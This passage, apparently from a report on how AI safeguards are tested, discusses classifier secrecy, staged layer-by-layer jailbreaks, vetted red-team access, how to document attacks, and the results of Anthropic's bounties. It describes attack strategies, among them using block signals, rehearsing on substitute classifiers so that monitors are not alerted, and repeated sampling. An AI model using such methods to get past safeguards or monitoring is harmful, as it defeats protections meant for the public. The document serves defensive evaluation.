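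The paper surveys other people's research, and its evidence is uneven. White-box attacks outperform black-box ones in image recognition, but the authors acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive against language models and that people write some of the most effective attacks by hand. Their case is therefore much weaker when a tester only wants to find a hole than when a developer wants to claim that no serious hole exists. Developers often make that kind of claim about safeguards, as when Anthropic wrote that nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5.

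In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offers a better defence of black-box testing, treating it as the minimum that any informative audit needs. Queries show how the actual system behaves, and they carry fewer risks than deeper access. Testing the actual system matters particularly for safeguards. An auditor could study a perfect copy of the bakery's output classifier for a month without discovering that the bakery had forgotten to switch it on in its mobile app, which a black-box tester might discover in a minute.

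### Changes the user does not see

Developers have sometimes changed which system answers a request without telling the person who sent it. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, it downgraded some requests about developing frontier AI models. The system card described the safeguards, but users got no notice when their requests triggered one. After users criticized this, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would make every such downgrade visible. Anyone who measured Fable 5's skill at AI research before the change may have mistaken a downgraded answer for the model's best work.

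OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that reroute high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber skills. At first, only a test version of one program displayed a notice of the switch, and OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days. The request logs did name the model that had answered. A tester who used another product in the meantime and did not have those logs could have recorded a weak answer from GPT-5.2 as evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was safe.

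In both cases, the error can make a safeguard look stronger, or a model look weaker, than it is, and the tester has no reason to suspect it. Repeating the test would not help, because the same hidden rule would probably apply again.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers have argued about secret designs for much longer than AI developers have. In 1883 the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Engineers now use the name Kerckhoffs's principle for the idea that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows how it works.

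Many people have to know a design to build and run it, so it will probably leak, and replacing it takes years. Keeping it secret also shuts out friendly experts who would have spotted mistakes. It is wiser to publish the design and keep only a short key secret.

Critics can use the principle to argue that AI developers lose little by publishing the design of a robust classifier. On this argument, a classifier that would fail once attackers understood it should not be called robust, because one careless employee could leak the design.

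The dilemma works for ciphers because a key is hard to guess and easy to replace. Every detail of AES, the standard modern cipher, is public, but its shortest keys have 128 bits, which allows 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possibilities. An attacker who tried a trillion keys a second would need roughly ten billion billion years to try them all. If a key leaks, its owner can immediately pick another with almost no effort, and knowing the old key doesn't help anyone guess the new one.

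No part of a classifier does the same job. Its weights are secret, but there are a great many of them, and replacing them means training the classifier again. The new classifier would learn from similar examples to separate safe requests from dangerous ones in a similar way, so a jailbreak that beat the old one might well beat it too. The threshold is a single number and easy to change, but a stricter threshold blocks more harmless requests. If the bakery tightened it every time a jailbreak leaked, its assistant would soon refuse ordinary questions about baking.

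A more fundamental difference is that a cipher only has to keep out people without the key, while a classifier has to allow a student's chemistry question and block a similar one from a poisoner. The classifier learns where to draw that line from a limited set of examples, and CNAS points out that a line learned this way always remains exploitable to some degree. A published classifier would therefore rarely collapse completely or hold up completely. More often, attackers would break it in fewer hours than a secret one, an outcome the dilemma does not cover.

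The principle is still a good rule for testing. A developer can have trusted people attack its safeguards with full knowledge of the design, and claim only as much robustness as the safeguards show against those attacks. It can do this without publishing its classifier scores. Developers already publish some of the design. Anthropic has described its two-stage classifier system in some detail, and it thinks attackers will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal activity than its final output.

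### The developers' case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy is that it forces attackers to practise on the live product, where each failure may set off a flag. Someone with a copy of the classifier, or of a similar one, can try thousands of variations without anyone noticing. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports AISI's view that, late in a joint project on biological safeguards, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of flags. An ordinary attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing. A developer that published its classifiers would therefore weaken both the classifiers and the monitoring.

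Feedback also helps attackers. They can use a score to see whether their last change to a prompt worked, and even the name of the layer that blocked it to decide where to work next. Developers discourage probing in other ways too. For example, Anthropic tries to disrupt coordinated attacks on Opus 5 by billing users for some requests that its classifiers block before any answer appears, including those blocked by its biology classifier.

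Leaks are also hard to undo, because a developer that tightens a classifier usually blocks more honest users, whereas a software company can often fix a bug without customers noticing. Even a temporary secret can be worth keeping. Where the harm is a biological weapon, a delay of a few months while defences improve could be very valuable. According to CNAS, closed models had been difficult to jailbreak because attackers could not see the internals and tailor attacks to them.

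An experiment from FAR.AI and AISI provides some numbers for this case. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) built an open-source system from a small language model, with one classifier checking its input and another checking its output. They set the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which favoured the defence because most products could tolerate far fewer refusals. They attacked the system with requests for clearly dangerous information and counted only the most harmful answers as successes.

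| Attack | What the attacker could see | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, not adapted to the system | Replies only | 0% |
| Staged attack on the system itself | Replies, and which layer blocked each request | 71% |
| Staged attack prepared on a substitute system | Everything in the substitute; only replies from the target | 33% |

A staged attack targets the layers one at a time. The 0% success rate shows that the layers stop attackers who have not adapted to them. When the system reveals which layer blocked a request, a staged attack can succeed on 71% of requests. That figure comes from the best of four versions of the attack, and a request counted as a success if any of up to 40 rewordings worked.

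The difference between 71% and 33% cannot be attributed to the visible layer alone. The researchers tuned the stronger attack on the target itself and used 507 hours of computing on powerful graphics chips, compared with 15 hours for the attack they prepared elsewhere. To save time, they also picked the best candidates for the 33% attack by checking the target's individual layers, which a real attacker in that position could not have done. Nobody has yet run the cleaner experiment, which would use the same attack and budget and hide only the name of the blocking layer.

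McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking components separately. When software connected directly to Opus 4, its responses showed which component had blocked a request. With GPT-5, an attacker could infer this from indirect signs. The researchers advise developers to make all refusals look alike and to avoid releasing safeguard models or close relatives of them. The 33% result especially supports the second recommendation, because an attack prepared on a relative needs few attempts on the real product and is less likely to alert its monitors.

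But secrecy alone does not stop black-box attackers, as Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues at UK AISI showed in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (February 2026).

Following the advice to make refusals look alike would make the bakery tester's ignorance a deliberate feature of the product. It would also make the product less useful to customers, since a programmer whose request fails wants to know whether to rephrase it, appeal or use another model. With Fable 5, Anthropic chose to name the classifier, even though McKenzie and colleagues had warned about similar disclosure in Opus 4 a year earlier. The conflict is easier to handle if testers get their information separately, so that developers need not reveal it to everyone through the public product.

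### Scores for vetted testers

A few government testers already have that separate route. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave red-teamers at AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) direct access to classifier scores, along with prototypes, design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities, and versions of the model that ranged from unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong defences. They found several universal jailbreaks. One led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because patching that one attack would have left the underlying weakness in place.

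OpenAI gave AISI comparable access from May 2025, including to the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies supplied non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

OpenAI notes that real attackers would not have had these tools, and that it had turned off account bans for the testers. A jailbreak that experts find with the help of classifier scores proves that a vulnerability exists, but not that an ordinary criminal would find it within a year. A developer could measure how much its secrecy slows attackers by giving classifier scores to one of two equally skilled teams and comparing how long each takes to find a jailbreak. It could cite the result in its safety case if the team without scores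 took, say, ten times as long, and could stop relying on secrecy if both teams finished in the same week.

The public sees only part of what these testers learn. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessors sign confidentiality agreements and that OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It describes the review as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published reports after being reviewed. But sample contract terms treat even the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, and readers of a published report have to trust that the review removed nothing important.

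Access is also voluntary. In September 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that AISI would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* links this to a reported White House request to withhold models until a US review was complete. By early October, AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to the UK's AI minister, but the announcement did not name every model. Outside checks are useful, but a company or a foreign government can suspend them, so customers can't assume that the next model will get one.

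### Testing one layer at a time

Developers have also let outsiders test single layers. OpenAI switched off selected safeguards so that AISI could probe the parts behind them. Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier for nuclear questions. Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some concerning and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the expected labels. This exercise was closer to a fixed test than to an attack, because it tested whether the classifier could recognise examples that Anthropic had chosen.

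A single layer's score doesn't show how strong the whole stack is. Suppose the bakery's input classifier and output classifier each miss 10% of attacks. Only 1% of attacks would get past both if the misses were unrelated, but 10% would if the classifiers had the same blind spots. McKenzie and colleagues also found that tricks that worked on separate layers sometimes interfered with one another and made the model's answers less useful, which helps the defender. A tester therefore needs results for each layer and for the complete system, preferably from the same set of attacks.

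Switching off safeguards is itself risky. OpenAI has disclosed incidents in which its models reached the public internet during cyber evaluations by outside organisations, including AISI. The tests used reduced safeguards and other conditions that differ from the ordinary product's. Anyone who receives a less protected model needs a secure place to run it.

### Version numbers, change logs and proof

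Developers make some use of version identifiers and change logs, as in OpenAI's request logs and the corrections to Fable 5's system card, but a tester cannot tell from either which version of the safeguards produced a given reply.

The bakery could fix this by stamping every reply with a safeguard version, such as "guard 14.2", and publishing a dated log of the changes in each version. The tester could then group her results by version and see which tests to repeat. Developers may object that the numbers would change constantly, since the daily updates that Clymer and colleagues envisage could produce 365 versions a year. The log could therefore separate routine retraining from design changes. Stamping replies with a version for the whole safeguard stack is only a proposal.

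A stamp such as "guard 14.2" also depends on the developer's honesty, since the developer could change its classifier and keep printing the same stamp. A cryptographic proof would remove most of that dependence. The evaluator computes a fingerprint of the tested system's files, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one letter. Special chips in the developer's servers compute the fingerprint of the software the servers load and sign it with a key the developer cannot read. An inspector or a customer's software then compares the two fingerprints. If they match, the server is running what the evaluator tested, and the developer has not had to publish the weights.

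Computer security already relies on signed statements like these, but using them to check safeguard tests is still only a proposal. The fingerprint would have to cover every layer, including rules that treat one account differently from another, and every update would break the match until someone tested the new version. A match would prove only that two systems are identical, so a bad classifier could still have a valid fingerprint.

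### Evaluators on the premises

Outsiders cannot answer some questions, such as who has been flagged and what will change next week, without records from inside the company. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors work in secure rooms at the developer's offices, where they could examine the full system without taking a copy away. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors also handle sensitive information under confidentiality rules, detailed contracts and laws against conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues think that, with similar measures, auditors might pose no greater risk of leaks than the developer's own employees.

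They also suggest a remote version, in which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers but cannot download the model. The auditors might first write their tests on a mock-up and then submit them to run on the real system. A clever series of requests might let someone reconstruct the weights, so the developer would need a way to object to particular requests, and a third party would have to settle any dispute.

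On-site evaluation is further along than cryptographic proof, since Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to embedding outside evaluators. How much it reveals will depend on what those evaluators are allowed to see. An on-site evaluator without access to the monitoring logs could not tell the bakery's tester whether her account had been flagged. Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit such access unless a law requires it.

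## How an attack should be documented

Other people learn about an attack from what the testers write down. Suppose the bakery's tester gets the lemon cake recipe out of the assistant and posts a screenshot. The screenshot proves that the assistant gave the recipe away once, but the bakery can't use it to reproduce the attack, and readers can't tell whether she succeeded on her first try or her five-hundredth. A usable record needs about a dozen fields, and leaving one out can change how readers interpret the result.

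### The system and the attack

The record should start with the system version and the date, because without them the developer can't tell whether the attack still works or where to look. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the product through which the user reached it and even the user's location. Of these details, most of the forms include only the model's name.

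The next field records the safeguard settings, including which layers were on, whether account bans applied, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Without this field, readers may mistake a result against a model with no safeguards for one against the full system. They also need the access field, because otherwise they may mistake an attack built using classifier scores for one that any customer could manage.

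The attack class names the general technique, such as role-play or automated search. The class alone is too vague for the developer, because many attacks have adjustable settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measured two families of attack on three models. The gap in success rate between the best single version of an attack and all its versions together ranged from 18 to 33 percentage points. A tester who tried only one version should say so, and the developer's copy should contain the exact settings.

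The set of harmful requests also needs checking, because some published sets include requests that are not clearly harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined 160 prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Each prompt was supposed to violate a provider's usage policy, but one asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. Of the ten prompts on political activities, the researchers judged only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy. Testers who use requests like these can report high success rates for requests that the safeguards were not meant to block.

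For the same reason, the record should include a baseline, the result of sending the same requests without the attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports such a baseline alongside its attack success rates. If the bakery's assistant gives out five recipes without an attack, a jailbreak that gets six has added only one.

### Counting attempts

Language models choose words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the attacker simply sends it again. If one try succeeds 10% of the time, the chance that ten independent tries all fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%. That leaves a 65% chance of at least one success. With a chance p per try and K tries, the general formula is

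P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack that works on 1% of tries has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. A 60% success rate reported without the number of attempts could therefore describe a safeguard that fails on most tries or one that fails on one try in a hundred.

The formula can't replace counting, because it assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose the tester's attack always works for 4 of the 40 recipes and never for the other 36. Her success rate is 10% after one try and still 10% after ten. The same first-try rate can lead to anything from 10% to 65% after ten independent tries, and attackers who learn from their failures may do better.

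Unequal numbers of attempts have distorted published comparisons of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack was tried 392 times on each request and counted as successful if any try worked, while the second was scored on a single answer per request. The first attack may still be better, but readers can't tell from these figures.

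The same team sent the 160 prompts, with no jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each at a very high temperature. At least one try succeeded for 83% of the prompts. The best jailbreak in the original comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different grader. Some of the prompts were tame, which probably made success easier.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but still large effect with fifty plainly harmful requests. Llama 2 refused all of them when asked once. When the researchers sent each request a hundred times, an AI grader found at least one harmful answer for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand put the figure at about 42%. Llama 2 is old and was tested without classifiers, so the size of the effect may differ in guarded commercial systems.

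The number of tries can even change which attack looks best. On another small model, Nguyen and colleagues first measured 64% for an attack that rewrites the request in five parallel searches, and 32% for one that places it in a fictional story. When they cut the first attack to a single search and gave the second five tries instead of one, the first scored 16% and the second 66%.

A good record includes the number of tries allowed per request, the rule for stopping, and the success rate after one try, after ten and at the end. The number of tries also matters for monitoring, because if an attack first works on the hundredth try, the developer could have noticed it from the 99 failures before that.

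### Who decides that an attack worked

Testers who make thousands of attempts rarely read every answer, so they use a program to grade the answers. The simplest graders look for refusal phrases such as "I can't help with that" and count everything else as a success. Nguyen and colleagues applied this grader and two others to eight attacks on three small models. An attack that translates requests into less common languages scored highest of the eight with the refusal-phrase grader (96.0%) and lowest with an AI grader that rates how specific and convincing an answer is (2.7%). The researchers read the 50 final answers from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English.

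Testers can correct for a grader's errors if experts read a sample of the answers and estimate two rates: how often the grader recognises a real success, and how often it mistakes a failure for one. On average,

reported rate = (true rate × share of successes recognised) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures mistaken for successes).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this equation to show how two equally safe systems can look different. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each, but the reported success rates are 60% and 46%. On the first system, the grader recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 76% and wrongly counts 16%. Once experts have measured those error rates, they can calculate the true rate from the reported one. For the first system,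 (60 − 30) / (90 − 30) gives 50%.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) ran six common graders on answers that people had already labelled. One test set held 330 answers, none of them refusals, and people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench grader agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the answers, but only 64.7% of the answers it flagged were real successes. These figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, of which 30 were failures, and missed about 18 successes. Its estimate of the attack success rate, 26%, was close to the true 22% only because the false flags and the misses partly cancelled out. A developer working through the flagged answers would have spent about a third of the effort on failed attacks.

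JADES, the most accurate of the six, splits a request into parts and scores the answer to each. It wrongly flagged only 3.9% of the failures in this set. The result is more convincing because JADES's inventors did not create this set, though they did create Mu's other test set.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results for automatic graders, which did barely better than chance. Much of the difference is probably because people labelled only answers that another grader had already marked as successes, which excluded the easy refusals. The researchers then multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of its marked successes that people had confirmed. In one comparison, this moved an attack that tries many variations of a prompt from first place to last, because every extra try had given the grader another chance to make a mistake. The direction of this finding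 is more reliable than its size, because the paper gives two different totals for its labels, and its percentages of harmful and harmless answers don't match its counts.

Graders also miss successful attacks, which is the more dangerous error when a developer wants to claim that a safeguard held. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one person read 618 answers, most of which the automatic grader had struggled to classify, and counted 494 breaches where the automatic labels gave 402. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automatic grading against human labels on 600 examples and found 89.0% agreement, but the grading missed 33% of true jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. A low measured success rate in biology may therefore partly reflect the grader's failure to recognise dangerous answers.

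Expert reviewers also make mistakes. Two specialists who labelled 700 answers for *GuidedBench* (2025) agreed with each other 93.43% of the time. The record should quote the rule for success and name the grader and its version. It should also state how many answers people read, whether they could see the grader's verdict, and how often they disagreed with it. If a program's scores guided the attack, a different grader should judge the final result, since the attack may have been tuned to exploit the first grader's errors.

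### Quality, effort and what happened next

Even a strict definition of success can include useless answers. Labellers for FAR.AI's leaderboard required technical answers to be specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess their accuracy, but an answer could meet that requirement and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted malicious code that wouldn't run as harmful if the model had complied with the request. The record of an attack should have a separate field for the quality of the answer, filled in by someone who knows the subject, because any later rating of the attack's severity will depend on it.

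The effort field covers hours, skill, money and computing, including any other models used to write or revise prompts. Without it, readers can't tell whether an attack took an amateur an afternoon or a specialist team a month. Transfer refers to whether the same attack works on other models. If nobody checks, the bakery may fix its assistant while similar products remain vulnerable to the same attack.

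The developer has to complete the monitoring field, since outside testers rarely see the alarms. If the field is blank, readers can't tell whether a criminal using the same attack would have kept their account long enough to get anything useful.

The record should end with the status of the fix: what changed, when, and whether anyone then attacked the new version with both the original prompt and modified ones. Without this, readers may keep worrying about an attack that no longer works, or trust a fix that stops only the exact wording in the report.

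### A standard form

Existing forms collect very different amounts of this information. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms, which ranged from 7 fields in OpenAI's form on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd to 53 in the form for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Long forms help people reproduce a flaw but discourage others from reporting one. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, the team proposed its own form, also called FLARE-AI, which builds on work that Longpre and others published in 2025.

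FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 30 in all. It opens with yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which questions follow, so someone reporting a jailbreak sees questions about malicious use that don't appear for an accidental fault. Reports involving abuse material follow a separate process, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal. The reporter then gets a file that other organisations' software can read.

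Security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had found before. Longpre and colleagues then clarified confusing terms and added missing "unknown" options. They leave it to future work to measure whether the form produces more reports or speeds up fixes. Because the form covers all kinds of AI flaws, a tester should still include in her description the details specific to attack experiments, such as the baseline, the number of tries and the grader.

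### Full and redacted versions

A complete record of an attack also tells readers how to repeat it, so most readers should get a shorter version. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the AAIMES Network, an international network of government evaluators, presents the Canadian AI Safety Institute's advice. The institute advises evaluators to disclose as much as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state the purpose of the test, the method, the exact system and settings, the limits of the results and any conflict of interest.

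The advice is to report confidence intervals in almost every evaluation. A model that gets 83 of 100 questions right might score anywhere from 74% to 89% on similar questions, so a rival that scores 87% may not be better. By the same kind of calculation, an attack that succeeds on 25 of 50 requests might succeed on anywhere from about 37% to 63% of similar requests.

Evaluators then withhold dangerous test material, attack methods that would help criminals, and test questions that could enter a later model's training data and spoil the test. The institute calls this selective disclosure. As in the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, trusted bodies can receive more than the public, and the developer may need the full findings. Before publishing anything about a jailbreak, evaluators should consider what a reader could infer from it.

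The table applies this advice to an invented attack on the bakery's assistant.

| Field | Full record, for the bakery | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Website assistant, guard 14.2, 14 September 2026 | The same |
| Safeguard settings | All layers and account bans on; default temperature | The same |
| Access | Black-box, through an ordinary customer account | The same |
| Attack class | Fictional framing, with the exact prompt | Fictional framing |
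| Requests | One for each of the 40 secret recipes, with the wording | One for each of the 40 secret recipes |
| Baseline | 1 recipe after ten plain requests for each | The same |
| Attempts | Ten per recipe, 400 in all, with a log of each | Ten per recipe, 400 in all |
| Success rule and grader | All ingredients in the right quantities. A program flagged 30 recipes; two pastry chefs read every flagged answer and confirmed 18 | The same |
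| Success rate | 4 recipes on the first try, 18 within ten | The same |
| Quality | 13 of the 18 included the full baking method; transcripts attached | 13 of the 18 included the full baking method |
| Effort | One professional tester, nine hours, $40 in fees | The same |
| Transfer | 6 recipes from the bakery's phone-ordering assistant | Works less well on one other product |
| Monitoring | Flagged the account at attempt 212; staff didn't look until the test was over | Flagged the account, but staff didn't act during the test |
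| Fix | Guard 14.6, 21 September, stops the original prompt; a reworked prompt, attached, still gets 3 recipes | The update of 21 September stops the original attack; a modified one still gets 3 recipes |

The public version shows that the chefs' count of 18 recipes out of forty supports a success rate of 45%, and that a headline rate of 75%, based on the program's 30 flags, would have been inflated. The baseline obtained only one recipe, so the attack achieved far more than repetition alone. If all forty recipes had been equally hard to obtain, a first-try rate of 10% would have led to about 26 recipes after ten tries. The attack obtained 18, which suggests that the assistant guards some recipes much better than others. Readers can also compare the version number with the bakery's change log to see whether the result is out of date.

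She can't check that the attack took place, that the chefs judged the answers correctly or that the tester reported every failure. She has to rely on someone who has seen the full record, such as a government institute, to confirm that the two versions agree. The tester could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record in the public one. The fingerprint wouldn't reveal the method, and if the bakery released the full record years later, anyone could use it to confirm that nobody had altered the record since.

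### A jailbreak published without its prompt

One researcher had to decide how much to redact from a real attack. In September 2025, he was generating transcripts of misbehaving AI agents to build monitoring systems. He found that, with minor changes, his prompt would make a leading model answer almost any harmful request. He spent two or three hours getting it to work reliably on one model and about three days confirming that it worked on three of four models without adjusting it for each one. He later tested it on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks.

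He published the results for each named model but withheld the prompt and how its parts fit together. He named the general techniques behind it, since other researchers had already described each one. When he reported which parts of the prompt mattered, he identified them only by number, so readers learn that removing one part crippled the attack on several models and that another part did nothing, but not what either part was. He also cut quantities and procedures from the sample answers, and he offered a private report to AI companies and government institutes.

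He worried that even this version might help someone rebuild the attack, and that naming the weakest models would lead attackers to target them. But he also thought publication would raise awareness and give developers a reason to improve. Before publishing, he had started notifying the developers he could reach.

When redacting, he kept most of what a reader needs to interpret the figures, including the set of requests, the model settings, the baseline, the grader and the score that counted as success. These details also show that he ran the set only once for each model and setting, so his success rates may understate what a persistent attacker could achieve, and a score of zero doesn't prove that the attack never works on that model.

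## How long an open attack effort should run

A single failed attack proves little, so developers also invite outsiders to keep trying to break a safeguard through bug bounties, public challenges and similar programmes, known here as open attack efforts. If nobody succeeds, the developer can report that the safeguard held, but readers also need to know how long the effort ran and who took part. Closing a programme too early can make a weak safeguard look strong, but if it never closes, customers don't know when they can start relying on the result.

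### Why surviving known attacks proves little

Researchers learned this from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture so slightly that a person sees no change, yet the program mislabels it. The standard attack calculates which tiny change to the pixels would push the program furthest towards a mistake, makes that change and repeats.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by a leading machine-learning conference. Each was claimed to withstand attackers who knew exactly how it worked. Seven relied on disrupting the calculation attackers use to find images that fool the program, for example by adding randomness, but such images still existed. The researchers found other ways to do the calculation and beat six of the seven completely and one partly. They point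 out that a single successful attack is enough to defeat a defence, so a defender has to show that none can succeed.

Inventors can test their own defences with adaptive attacks before they publish. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied thirteen defences whose inventors had tried to do this, and got past all thirteen. The inventors had used the right kind of test but had not taken it far enough. The researchers had to tailor their attacks because no single strategy would have worked on every defence.

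The same pattern has appeared with language models. Nasr and colleagues also attacked MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions hidden in the text it reads. A fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. The adaptive search also got past MELON, a defence that relies on a hidden check, 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

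The same team ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. Against some of the defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, while the human attackers collectively succeeded in all of them. A developer who relied on the search alone would have wrongly judged nearly a third of those scenarios safe.

Recent commercial models show a similar split. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests and found that both models stopped nearly all attacks that only disguised a request in a fixed way. Most successful attacks adjusted themselves after each failure.

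A developer therefore needs people who will study the particular safeguard and keep changing their approach, which takes time.

### Anthropic's bounties and public challenge

Among the sources discussed here, Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on open attack efforts, starting with a bounty on an early version of its classifiers. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports 800 applications and 405 invitations. It counts 183 participants as active because they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the classifiers at least three times.

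For two months, participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. For most of the programme, participants could submit an attack, learn which answers had passed, and try again.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine reached that level on more than six questions. Some of those nine might have counted as universal under the looser majority rule that Cunningham and colleagues state. The researchers thought many of the high scores were due more to weaknesses in the grading than to real holes in the safeguards. Some attackers had reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others had obtained long, rambling answers that happened to mention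 enough of the expected terms.

One report seemed to answer everything. The team found that a software error had let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or pieces of words) after the output classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a jailbreak of the classifier, which is fair in a study of classifiers. But a criminal would still have had the answers, so a developer should report such a failure alongside the others.

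Anthropic's headline figure of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. The researchers estimated the hours from server logs and checked them against participants' own reports. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that participants may have overstated their hours, which would make the estimate too high.

The public challenge ran from 3 to 10 February 2025 and set eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of attempts. It offered no prize until 5 February, when it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

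Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their techniques universal and another borderline universal, because its inventor had to give the model parts of the answer to the last question. The other two winners used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

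The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a poisoning would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in ordinary use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed the weaknesses their users had found.

The 2026 classifiers came out of a longer series of bounties, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. Cunningham and colleagues tested four systems. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it gets the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, and universal if it gets all eight answered at that level of detail.

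| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4, found after 27 hours on average |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, found after 100 hours |
| Small classifier followed by a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty; outside experts found some |
| Final system, with a detector inside the model | 198,000 | 1, found after 30 hours | None |

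The final system has the best record, but it also received the fewest attempts. It had one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If every attempt on either system had the same chance of success, the final system would still have no more than one of the 14 serious jailbreaks about 15% of the time. The improvement is plausible, particularly since the design addresses known weaknesses, but these counts alone don't establish it.

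### A system too strict to sell

The system in the original two-month bounty refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Sharma and colleagues call its refusal rates impractically high, and Anthropic wrote that the system might not be practical to deploy.

The bounty showed that classifiers could resist a large group of attackers if their owner accepted enough false alarms, but it did not show how long a usable version would last.

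Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, and tested it on machine-written attacks. Separately, it replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts against classifiers built with the improved method, which let through fewer attacks than the originals had. But the participants had not designed those prompts to beat the newer classifiers, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, so the comparison used a fixed set of attacks.

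The public challenge gives some idea of how well the technique works when attackers can adapt to it. Anthropic did not say in its announcement how often the demonstration version refused harmless requests, so readers can't tell how close that version was to a product.

The roughly 1,700 hours of testing in the 2026 bounty are better evidence about a real product than the 3,000 or more hours spent on the stricter prototype, because the bounty's final system flagged only 0.05% of production traffic during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

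### Faster breaks by government experts

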